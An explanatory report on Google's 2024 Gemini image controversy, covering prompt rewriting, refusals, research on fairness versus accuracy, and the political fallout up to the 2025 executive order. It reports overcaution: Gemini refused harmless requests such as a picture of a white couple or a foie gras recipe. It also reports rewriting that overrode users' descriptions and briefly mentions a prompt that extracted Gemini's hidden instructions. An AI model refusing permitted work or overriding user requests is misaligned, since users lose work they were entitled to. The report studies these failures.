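# The February 2024 Gemini image controversy and the conservative campaign against "woke AI"

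## Why Gemini varied the people in its pictures, and why that failed (2022 to February 2024)

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers, founders of the United States and popes as people of many races, and it sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Google switched off pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching them, and apologised the next day. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, and many American conservatives took the images as proof that AI companies build progressive politics into their products, which they called "woke AI". In July 2025 a US executive order against "woke AI" listed the Gemini pictures as its first example. Image generators tend to draw mostly white people and to repeat stereotypes. Google had deliberately adjusted Gemini to correct this, but the adjustment overcorrected and caused the errors.

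### Where the stereotypes come from

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, from which it learns which visual features go with which words. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and changes it in small steps until an image appears. The details differ between models. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation for two recent ones, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, as dx/dt = v(x, t, c). Here x is the unfinished image, t is the stage of the process, c is the prompt, and v is the direction in which the model has learned to change x next. Starting from different noise leads to a different picture.

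A prompt guides every step of image generation but leaves most details open. "A doctor" specifies a profession but not sex, age or race. The model still has to draw a face, and it is most likely to draw the kind that appeared most often with the word in its training data. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), most training images come from the web, chiefly from the United States and Europe, so the results reflect the associations of American and European internet users. Training can also exaggerate an imbalance. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Perera and Patel in which a model trained on faces that were 57.5% white and 42.5% Black drew white people 65.7% of the time.

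Journalists had documented the effect well before Gemini generated images of people. In 2023 Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg analysed Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. They found that the chief executives in its images were white men and that women were "rarely doctors, lawyers or judges" (quoted in Baum and Villasenor, 2024, *Rendering misrepresentation*). The Washington Post asked a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, for images of a person receiving social services. The model produced only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were white and 27% were Black.

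### The remedies before Gemini

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that companies should fix the training data first. That is slow and costly with billions of captioned images, and it can have side effects. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, the models sometimes drew more men and fewer women, according to the company's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. OpenAI then gave the remaining images of women more weight in training. The filter had shifted the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, and reweighting reduced both shifts to about 1%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*.

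Another option is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. According to Peinl, Shen and colleagues used it in 2023 to cut a bias score from 0.60 to 0.32 for gender and from 0.39 to 0.30 for race. Chen and colleagues note that every new fairness goal requires another round of fine-tuning, and each round can damage the model's ordinary abilities.

Prompt rewriting uses software to change or add to the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The image model itself doesn't change. The software is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and replies in text. Rewriting takes few resources, and a developer can add it in the last weeks before a launch.

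In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 "at the system level" for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain the method. OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3, which it connected to ChatGPT in October 2023. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT already rewrote each prompt to add detail, and OpenAI responded by tuning it to specify more diverse people where the user had left this open, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

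According to the same document, rewriting sometimes changed the user's meaning, added people to scenes or gave human features to non-human things. OpenAI had also tried using a second LLM to revise the prompt again. The best such set-up scored 77.1 on OpenAI's tests of how well the rewriting matched its aims, compared with 64.0 for the version it released. OpenAI chose the lower-scoring version because it was faster and simpler.

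Outside tests of DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 show that small differences in wording could affect whether the system added a request for diversity when it rewrote a prompt. When Baum and Villasenor typed "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they typed only "rich people", the system did not add this request. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompts did not specify ethnicity, sex or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

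Companies had a commercial reason to vary the people in their pictures as well as an ethical one. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* pointed out that a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking, so a mixed set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits the user. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, gave this reason himself when he said Google designed the feature to "reflect our global user base" (Fortune, 2024). Adobe pursued the same goal by matching the people in its pictures to the location in the user's profile, according to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*.

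### From prompt to picture in Gemini

On the best available account, a request passed through four steps:

1. The user typed a prompt into Gemini, which is an LLM with a chat window.
2. Gemini, or a smaller LLM behind it, wrote a new and longer prompt, often with ethnicities added.
3. Imagen 2, a separate text-to-image model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made pictures from the new prompt.
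4. Gemini showed the pictures to the user.

Google confirmed only part of this. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the feature ran on Imagen 2 and that Google had "tuned" it to show a range of people. He did not mention rewritten prompts, and "tuned" could mean hidden instructions, further training or both.

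The evidence for the second step comes from users and reporters. McKay reports that about two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev published a prompt that made Gemini reveal its hidden instructions, and observed that Google's changes explicitly added different ethnicities. In Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a reporter asked for people in medieval England through ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2 but didn't pass requests through Gemini first, and got historically plausible pictures. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that the error came from the layer before the image model.

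A more famous screenshot, which a user posted on 21 February, is weaker evidence. In it, Gemini was asked for the founders of the company Fairchild Semiconductor and offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the visible request mentioned none. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) lists the post among the signs of hidden additions to prompts. But a proposed correction on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), argued that the user had edited the prompt after asking for diversity. The screenshot alone cannot show which explanation is right.

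The fullest description comes from Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, which cites unnamed employees and was published by Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to Google's diversity policies. According to Solana, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller LLM used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this LLM on examples from another LLM, which worked from several pages of diversity instructions. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a list of requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench, and a Native American in a hard hat. Gemini then ran safety checks before and after the image model drew the pictures. Solana's sources also said that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch. Google has not confirmed any of this.

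Mitchell suggested to The Washington Post that Google might instead have generated, say, ten pictures, ranked those with darker skin higher and shown the top four. That would produce similar results without rewriting prompts. However, Gostev's finding and the employees' account both favour rewriting, and no comparable evidence for ranking has emerged.

### The two faults Google named

Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular culture or period, should produce exactly that. The first fault he identified was that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

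An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose a system follows the rule "vary ethnicity", makes four pictures for each request, and picks the ethnicity in each picture at random from four equally likely groups, one of them white. For "a doctor" the rule works well, since most sets show two or three of the groups and none of the pictures is false. For "a German soldier in 1943" the chance that all four soldiers are white is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. In the other 255 cases, the rule makes at least one soldier non-white without regard to history. An exception for prompts that name an ethnicity would not help, since "a German soldier in 1943" names none. The system needs to apply historical knowledge before it adds an ethnicity.

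Gemini could have avoided some errors without any knowledge of history, just by following the user's description. On 9 February a Reddit user posted a picture Gemini had made when asked for a blonde-haired, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman. The woman in the picture was not white. According to Know Your Meme, DALL-E drew a white woman from the same prompt.

The second fault was that Gemini refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated these prompts as sensitive. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) described a user who asked for a glamour shot of a couple several times, changing only the ethnicity. Gemini drew Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused to draw a white one, citing the risk of "harmful stereotypes". Google did not explain why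 the model became more cautious. Platformer attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting, but rewriting a prompt would not by itself block a picture, and Raghavan treated the two faults as separate.

Neither fault affected every request. Shortly before the pause, a reporter for The Washington Post asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several others, and got white people.

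### Measuring variety against accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) tested the problem on 756 groups of people from real historical events. The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, first with a plain prompt and then with an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". They used software to classify the faces and compared the results with a record they had built from Wikipedia. The added phrases cut factual accuracy by 11.03% on average. The researchers could not test Gemini because Google had turned off its pictures of people.

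Even without a diversity phrase in the prompt, DALL-E 3 scored only 64.9% on showing the right racial groups. Adding the phrase lowered the score to about 56.5%. When Wan and colleagues kept the phrase but had an LLM first look up who had taken part in the event, the score rose to between 68 and 70%.

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) derives a mathematical limit on how well a single model can score on both factuality and fairness.

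If the true answer to a question is one group out of four, an even spread of answers across the four is wrong three times in four. But this conflict between variety and accuracy applies within a single question. A system that can tell "a doctor" from "a German soldier in 1943" can vary the people it shows for the first prompt without doing so for the second.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a test called DivBench around that distinction. It has 60 prompts. Twenty leave the person open ("ceo", "farmer"), 20 imply a gender ("pope", "actress") and 20 imply a race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models, and a further AI model labelled the people in them. Two scores capture the two ways to fail:

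- Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong there. If "samurai" yields people from all four of the test's racial groups when only one is right, precision for race is 1/4.
- Recall is the share of the groups that belong there which the model shows. If "ceo" yields only Western faces when all four groups are possible, recall for race is 1/4.

Nearly all the models, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX, DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, rarely added people who did not belong but showed too little variety where the prompt allowed it. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It varied people the most, both where the prompt allowed it and where it did not. Gemini's 2024 failure was therefore unusual among image generators by 2025, while the older problem of too little variety was still common.

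Friedrich and colleagues then tried remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Changing gender and race at random, regardless of the prompt, repeated Gemini's mistake. The best results came from having an LLM identify which attributes a prompt left open before rewriting it. Prompt rewriting probably also caused the trouble at Google, but this version took account of context. The test used only sixty prompts, though, and the model that labelled the images has its own biases.

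Peinl reached a similar result with the viral Gemini prompts. Four ordinary LLMs rewrote prompts for three image generators. On prompts about jobs, the share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images rose from 25.4% to around 55% with three of the LLMs and to 47.5% with the fourth. The LLMs handled most historical prompts correctly, but one LLM's rewrite specified female kings of England and another's specified a female pope. Results were worse for long, detailed prompts, because the LLMs often overrode the user's instructions.

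By early 2026, Google's pictures had a very different default. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that didn't mention sex, race or age. Software classified 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white, and found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures. It classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men, though a single word in the prompt could reverse GPT's gender balance.

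| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Automatic race labels are imprecise, and Balestri's separate measurements of skin colour showed more variety in Gemini's pictures than in GPT's. The audit examined only the pictures, so it cannot show whether Google removed its old tuning or replaced it.

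Results also depend on what the pictures are compared with. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares them with the US census, using prompts that include occupations and places. Google's Imagen-4 Fast came second-closest to the census overall, with an average distance of 0.312, where 0 is a perfect match. FLUX Schnell came closest, at 0.310. Imagen-4 Fast still over-represented white people by 20% on the prompts about occupations.

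The census is only one possible target. Peinl observes that research on image bias usually takes equal numbers of men and women as its target without defending that choice, although fewer than 3% of Germany's professional firefighters are women. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) tests a method that steers prompts towards a stated target, such as equal shares of six skin tones. Pictures of "a person suspected of crime" had skewed towards dark skin, but with that target they were spread almost evenly across the six tones.

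## The images, the pause and the dispute over their cause (February to August 2024)

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). It renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. The feature was free, but Google did not initially offer it in the European Union, Switzerland or the UK, according to The Decoder's *Google's Bard gets free image generator based on Imagen 2*. In *Bard's latest updates*, Google said it had designed the feature "with responsibility in mind" and listed its safeguards: a hidden watermark, limits on violent and sexual content, and filters against pictures of named people. Google did not mention there that it also adjusted the ethnicity of the people in the pictures.

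### From the first complaints to the apology

Complaints spread widely in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that showed mostly people of colour. According to Robertson's report for The Verge, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, right-wing accounts then began asking for images of historical figures. On 21 February Mike Wacker, a former Google software engineer, posted pictures of the American founders and said that asking for more historical accuracy had made them less accurate.

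Not everyone who shared the pictures objected to Google's aim. One person who posted the images of German soldiers from 1943 thought it was good to show diversity in certain cases, but said, "The stupid move here is Gemini isn't doing it in a nuanced way." Others described the pictures as part of a conspiracy to avoid showing white people, and at least one account used a coded antisemitic reference to assign blame.

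Robertson's own trials on 21 February gave mixed results. A request for the Founding Fathers produced groups of almost exclusively white men, and "an American woman" produced some women who looked white. But "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Gemini refused to draw German soldiers for Robertson on a desktop computer, but a colleague using the mobile app got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Google may already have been changing the system that day, so these trials are not reliable evidence of how it behaved earlier in the week.

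Google first responded publicly that afternoon on X, saying that Gemini drew a wide range of people, which was generally a good thing, but that it was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, wrote that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and promised further tuning, but Google did not yet withdraw anything.

The next morning, 22 February, Google paused the generation of all pictures of people and promised to release an improved version soon (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 23 February Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the apology, which went further than the statement on X. He called the images "embarrassing and wrong", said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he would not promise that Gemini would stop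 producing offensive results. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Florida station WSVN, called his account a "partial explanation".

### The text answers and Pichai's memo

Pausing the pictures did not end the complaints, because users had started to test Gemini's written answers. These examples circulated most widely:

- Asked whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini replied: "It is not possible to say who definitively impacted society more." The pollster Nate Silver posted this answer on 25 February, according to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*.
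- Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini found it "difficult to say definitively". MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* reported that Gemini later gave a different answer, which held Stalin responsible for millions of deaths.
- Gemini made a case for having no children but not for having a large family. It also refused a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, while treating cannibalism as a matter with many shades of grey. The journalist Tim Carney found these answers, which Ross Douthat recounted in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024).

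The Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said on 23 February that Gemini's answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi broke India's information technology rules, Deccan Herald (2024) reported.

These screenshots came from people looking for bad answers, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try, though Silver reproduced the answer about Musk and Hitler. Declining to rank Hitler against Musk is evasive but favours no recognisable political programme. Arguing for one side of a question and refusing to argue for the other is much better evidence of a political lean.

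Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addressed both the pictures and the text in a memo to staff on 27 February. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which was "completely unacceptable", and that "we got it wrong". The memo promised "structural changes", new product guidelines, better launch procedures, technical recommendations, and more rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes* quoted the memo at length and noted that Google had not yet explained what these changes would involve.

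The news sites Semafor and The Verge obtained and published the internal memo, and Google confirmed to Fortune that it was genuine but declined to comment further, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*. Pichai's concession is the strongest Google made, and the only one that covered specific problems with the text. Raghavan's public post dealt with pictures and added only a general warning that Gemini might be unreliable on "hot-button topics". On 3 June the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance complained in a letter to Pichai that Google had still made no public statement about the text answers (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2024)). Pichai did not specify in the memo which responses showed bias, or against whom.

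### What Musk and leading conservatives said

Musk, whose company xAI makes the competing chatbot Grok, posted about Gemini for a week. On the night of the pause, he was glad that Google had "overplayed their hand", because it made the company's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all" (The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist, sexist' amid AI bot wars*). He also called Krawczyk, whose old political posts critics were circulating, "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". By 26 February his concern had widened from one feature to the whole company. He wrote that "this is extremely alarming", since Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product and YouTube (Lokmat Times' *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming* (2024)). Two days later he called Gemini "super racist and sexist", according to Eastern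 Mirror (2024).

Jesse Watters, a Fox News host, wrote on 23 February that Gemini "hates white people". Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description of the results, not an insult.

Politicians soon began making demands of the company. In early March Vance, then a senator for Ohio, told Fox that Google was "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and called for the government to break it up. Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle* also reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had written to Google's parent company, Alphabet, asking whether the Biden administration had influenced Gemini. Vance's hostility to Google predated the pictures and had other grounds. According to CityBeat, his X post calling for a break-up reshared a claim that Google was "rigging" the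 2024 election through its search results.

### The share price, Brin's remarks and the return of the feature

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 4.4% on Monday 26 February, which took more than $70 billion off the company's value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the fall since the day of the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the controversy, because investors already feared that AI would draw people away from Google's search engine. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research whose concern was commercial rather than political, warned that the trouble could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" and give competitors an opening.

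"We definitely messed up on the image generation," Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at a gathering in San Francisco in early March, blaming mostly "not thorough testing". He also said that Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. Brin estimated that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*.

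Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had expected pictures of people to return within a couple of weeks, according to The Hub, but they took six months. In late August 2024 Google replaced the Imagen 2 model with Imagen 3 and began to offer pictures of people again as an "early access version", in English, to subscribers on its paid Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans. Google's *New in Gemini* credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming. Google still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all depictions of minors. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that some free accounts in the United States gained the feature only in early 2025.

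### Explanation one: poor testing

Raghavan and Brin both described a well-meant adjustment that Google had not tested enough. That explanation fits the pictures well, because an adjustment that ignored context could produce them by accident. It also fits the remedy, since Google could measure improvement within days once it had a list of failing prompts.

It is less convincing as an account of how the feature passed review. Silver wrote on 23 February that asking for images of groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players "is the base case, not an edge case". Such prompts are easy for testers to think of. If Solana's sources are right that people warned the team before launch, testing had already found the problem and somebody decided to go ahead. The three senators asked Google in June whether it had known about the faults before release and, if so, why it had felt comfortable releasing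 the product.

Poor testing also cannot explain why the text answers leaned in one direction, only why Google did not catch them. Brin replied, without offering measurements, that any chatbot, including ChatGPT and Grok, will produce answers that "feel far left" if people test it deeply enough. If he is right, at least part of the lean comes from something that AI companies share.

### Explanation two: a culture that made objections costly

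Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, changed his explanation within a week. On 21 February he accused Google of timidity, saying it was so afraid of being accused of bias that it would rather falsify history. After the text answers appeared, he decided that fear was not the full explanation, because a timid company would not let its product express such opinions. He now blamed Google's culture. He drew on Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, who argued that a successful company's basic assumptions become so familiar that its members stop noticing or debating them. Thompson compared Google to Microsoft, whose staff held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 while their own phone business was failing. He wanted Google to remove the employees who used the company to pursue a political programme, and the managers who had let them, including Pichai.

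Almost every employee Solana interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear", and they described a company of isolated teams connected only by the human resources department. One person close to the image project said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. But Solana concluded that the politics were "only a symptom" and that the larger problem was that "nobody's in charge". None of his sources could name a person responsible for the failure.

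*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), an article for The Free Press, reported similar accounts from former employees, who said that managers discouraged them from hiring white men and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. Several critics linked this to James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017 after he wrote a memo calling the company an "ideological echo chamber". A former employee writing in The American Mind's *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?* argued that someone among Google's more than 100,000 staff must have noticed the faults, and asked why the company's culture "incentivizes silence".

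The culture explanation addresses why nobody stopped an obvious error, which poor testing alone does not explain. But the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent witness in The Free Press, worked in Google's investment arm and left in 2019, years before anyone built the feature. Google Ventures called his claims about hiring there "baseless and factually inaccurate". Wacker also left in 2019 and said Google had fired him for his outspoken conservative views. Testimony about promotions may describe a real atmosphere, but it does not show how the image team made its decisions.

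The accounts also conflict. Thompson thought staff shared an assumption and could not see the problem, while a piece in The American Mind argued that they saw it and kept quiet. Solana's sources said that people did warn the team, and that offers of help from other teams were "either lost or ignored", which suggests bad management as much as fear. Google's culture also cannot fully explain the adjustment itself, because OpenAI had already rewritten users' prompts to add diversity.

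### Explanation three: deliberate bias against white people

Musk, Watters and Vance treated the results as intended. The Daily Signal's *Google’s Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers* made the claim most directly, stating that Gemini "was programmed and designed to be this way" and that no technical glitch was to blame. The senators were more cautious in their letter than in their press release. In the letter, they wrote that Gemini "may be misrepresenting reality in certain contexts". In the press release, Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), they accused it of producing outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts.

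Google admitted that its engineers deliberately tuned Gemini to vary the people in its images, so that part of the claim is true. The dispute is over whether the engineers also meant to falsify history or to exclude white people.

The refusals are the best evidence that they did. When Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini declined because the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". Google never explained why Gemini drew other groups on request. Solana's sources also said the team regretted the images of Black and Asian Nazis because they offended people of colour, not because Gemini had left out white people. If that is accurate, some of the staff cared far more about offending people of colour than about leaving out white people.

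The pictures are evidence against a plan to exclude white people, because nobody who wanted to flatter minorities would choose to show them in Nazi uniform. Gemini also drew white people for many ordinary requests. Even the set of German soldiers that The Verge obtained included a white man, so The Free Press overstated when it wrote that Gemini showed "almost exclusively" Black Nazis. Google withdrew the feature within a day of its first statement. Solana, who had inside sources and no sympathy for Google's diversity policies, still reported confusion, whereas a deliberate scheme would need someone giving orders.

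The disagreement is partly about what "racist" means. A system that draws a Chinese couple but refuses to draw a white one treats people differently by race, whatever its makers intended, and critics who meant only this had solid evidence. Musk's claim about Google's "programming" is also about motive, and no document or named witness from the Gemini team has supported it.

### Explanation four: too little ethics work

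Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics, whose researchers had warned for years about bias in such systems. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team, answered them in an essay for Time, "Ethical AI Isn't to Blame for Google's Gemini Debacle". She argued that Google had skipped a standard step. Before release, developers should list a product's foreseeable uses, including misuse, and decide what a good result would be for each. For an image generator, the list would soon include historical scenes. The system could then try to determine whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious.

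Mitchell thought the team had got another step right by foreseeing that the model would show too many white people. She suspected that it did this part and not the rest because of publicity. Google's photo software had labelled a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, so executives could easily imagine another scandal of that kind but found it harder to imagine one about missing white people. She also said, as a guess, that the employees best able to foresee such uses had too little power.

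Her diagnosis fits the pictures closely, and the later tests by Friedrich and colleagues support her remedy. It explains the one-sided text answers much less well. Mitchell had a stake in the argument, since she was a leading figure in the field under attack and Google had dismissed her.

Her critics replied that Google had listened to the ethicists too much. Timnit Gebru, who led the ethics team with Mitchell, left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper warning that AI models would over-represent dominant viewpoints. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A writer for UnHerd argued that while Gebru lost her job, "she certainly won the argument", and that Google then "hyper-corrected" by building a model biased against the dominant group. Solana's reporting gives this some support, since his sources said that Google's Responsible AI team was the main champion of the diversity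 system. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google did too little work of this kind.

Mitchell's point still holds if the issue is the quality of the work rather than the amount. Google could have adopted the ethicists' concern about white-dominated pictures while ignoring their method of examining each use. But even with a list of foreseeable uses, someone at Google still has to decide what a good picture of "an American woman" looks like and which requests are harmful enough to refuse. Many of the conservatives who objected to Gemini did not trust Google's staff to make those decisions.

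## From a product failure to an executive order (March 2024 to July 2025)

Google's apologies did not satisfy conservatives who believed its staff had built their own politics into Gemini. Over the following 17 months, investors and politicians allied with Donald Trump made the pictures their standard example of "woke AI". In July 2025, Trump cited the pictures in an executive order that restricts which AI models federal agencies may buy.

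### How the pictures became a political example

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, complained in 2024 that Gemini could not give accurate answers because Google had "so programmed" it with diversity and inclusion. O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, described "Black George Washington" as a parable taken up by Musk, Vance, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Republican lawmakers. The memorable phrase left out Gemini's refusals to draw white people and its disputed text answers, which were better evidence of unequal treatment.

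Andreessen made a much stronger accusation on a podcast in December 2024. "It's 100% intentional," he said, claiming that an override in Google's system meant "Everybody has to be Black". *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report carried in The Star, also quotes his claim that "squads" of employees write such policies down and encode them. Solana's sources also described written diversity instructions, which fits part of Andreessen's account. But Gemini also drew Asian and Native American people, and white people for many ordinary requests, so the rule he described cannot have existed.

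Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative views. Some studies had found left-of-centre answers to policy questions, but experts said the answers often depended on the wording of the question or on the web pages the chatbot was summarising.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that Musk presented his competing chatbot, Grok, as an antidote to left-leaning AI tools. It welcomed this, arguing that the bias of any one chatbot matters less if users can choose between chatbots with different outlooks.

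When Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis wrote to Google with Vance and Mike Lee in June 2024, she said she feared that Gemini would be used "to tilt the political scales and rewrite history". In a press release, her office also complained that Gemini, unlike its competitors, had refused to answer a question about whether Hamas was a designated terror group.

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours. Three days later he signed an order calling for AI free of ideological bias and for an action plan within 180 days. He made Sacks his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency and gave him a leading part in that plan. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes threatened Biden-era efforts to curb the government's use of AI tools that discriminate by race, gender or disability, such as face recognition systems linked to wrongful arrests of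 Black men.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance, by then vice president, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Most of his speech was about economic opportunity and the danger of too much regulation, but one of his four main points was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias". He used the Gemini episode to support this point without naming Google. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that image generators had tried "to tell us that George Washington was black", or that American "doughboys", the infantry of the First World War, were women. He said people laughed about this now but should remember its lessons. He promised that AI systems developed in America would be free from ideological bias and would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech". Pichai was sitting nearby, according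 to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*.

Vance blamed "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" for promoting "ahistorical social agendas through AI", but nobody had shown that a government or a nonprofit had any part in Gemini's pictures. Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee had asked Alphabet in 2024 whether the Biden administration influenced Gemini. Still looking for evidence of government pressure, Jordan subpoenaed the company on 6 March 2025 for communications from or about the executive branch (Goba, 2025, *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*). The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into alleged bias at technology companies. It reflected Jordan's suspicions but did not show that the government had pressured Alphabet.

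Vance had promised both lighter regulation of AI and a guarantee about its political content, which are hard to combine. Trump addressed this in July by setting conditions only on the AI that the government buys.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. Sacks credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who had campaigned against DEI in colleges and workplaces, with helping draft it. Sacks wrote on X that when officials asked him how to define "woke", he told them there was "only one person to call". Rufo replied that he had also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems", according to The Star.

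Even so, the word "woke" appears only in the title. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), attacks DEI instead, which it calls "an existential threat to reliable AI". In the context of AI, it defines DEI as including:

- the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex
- the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs"
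- the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discrimination by race or sex.

Google would agree that a chatbot should not distort facts or discriminate. The item on representation is more contentious because it could also cover varied pictures of doctors. Such pictures don't misrepresent any facts, and Google had defended them as the purpose of its adjustment.

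The order then gives three examples without naming any company. The first is an image model that gave popes, American founders and Vikings the wrong race or sex. This is plainly Gemini, and the senators' press release of June 2024 had listed the same three groups. The second is "another AI model" that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

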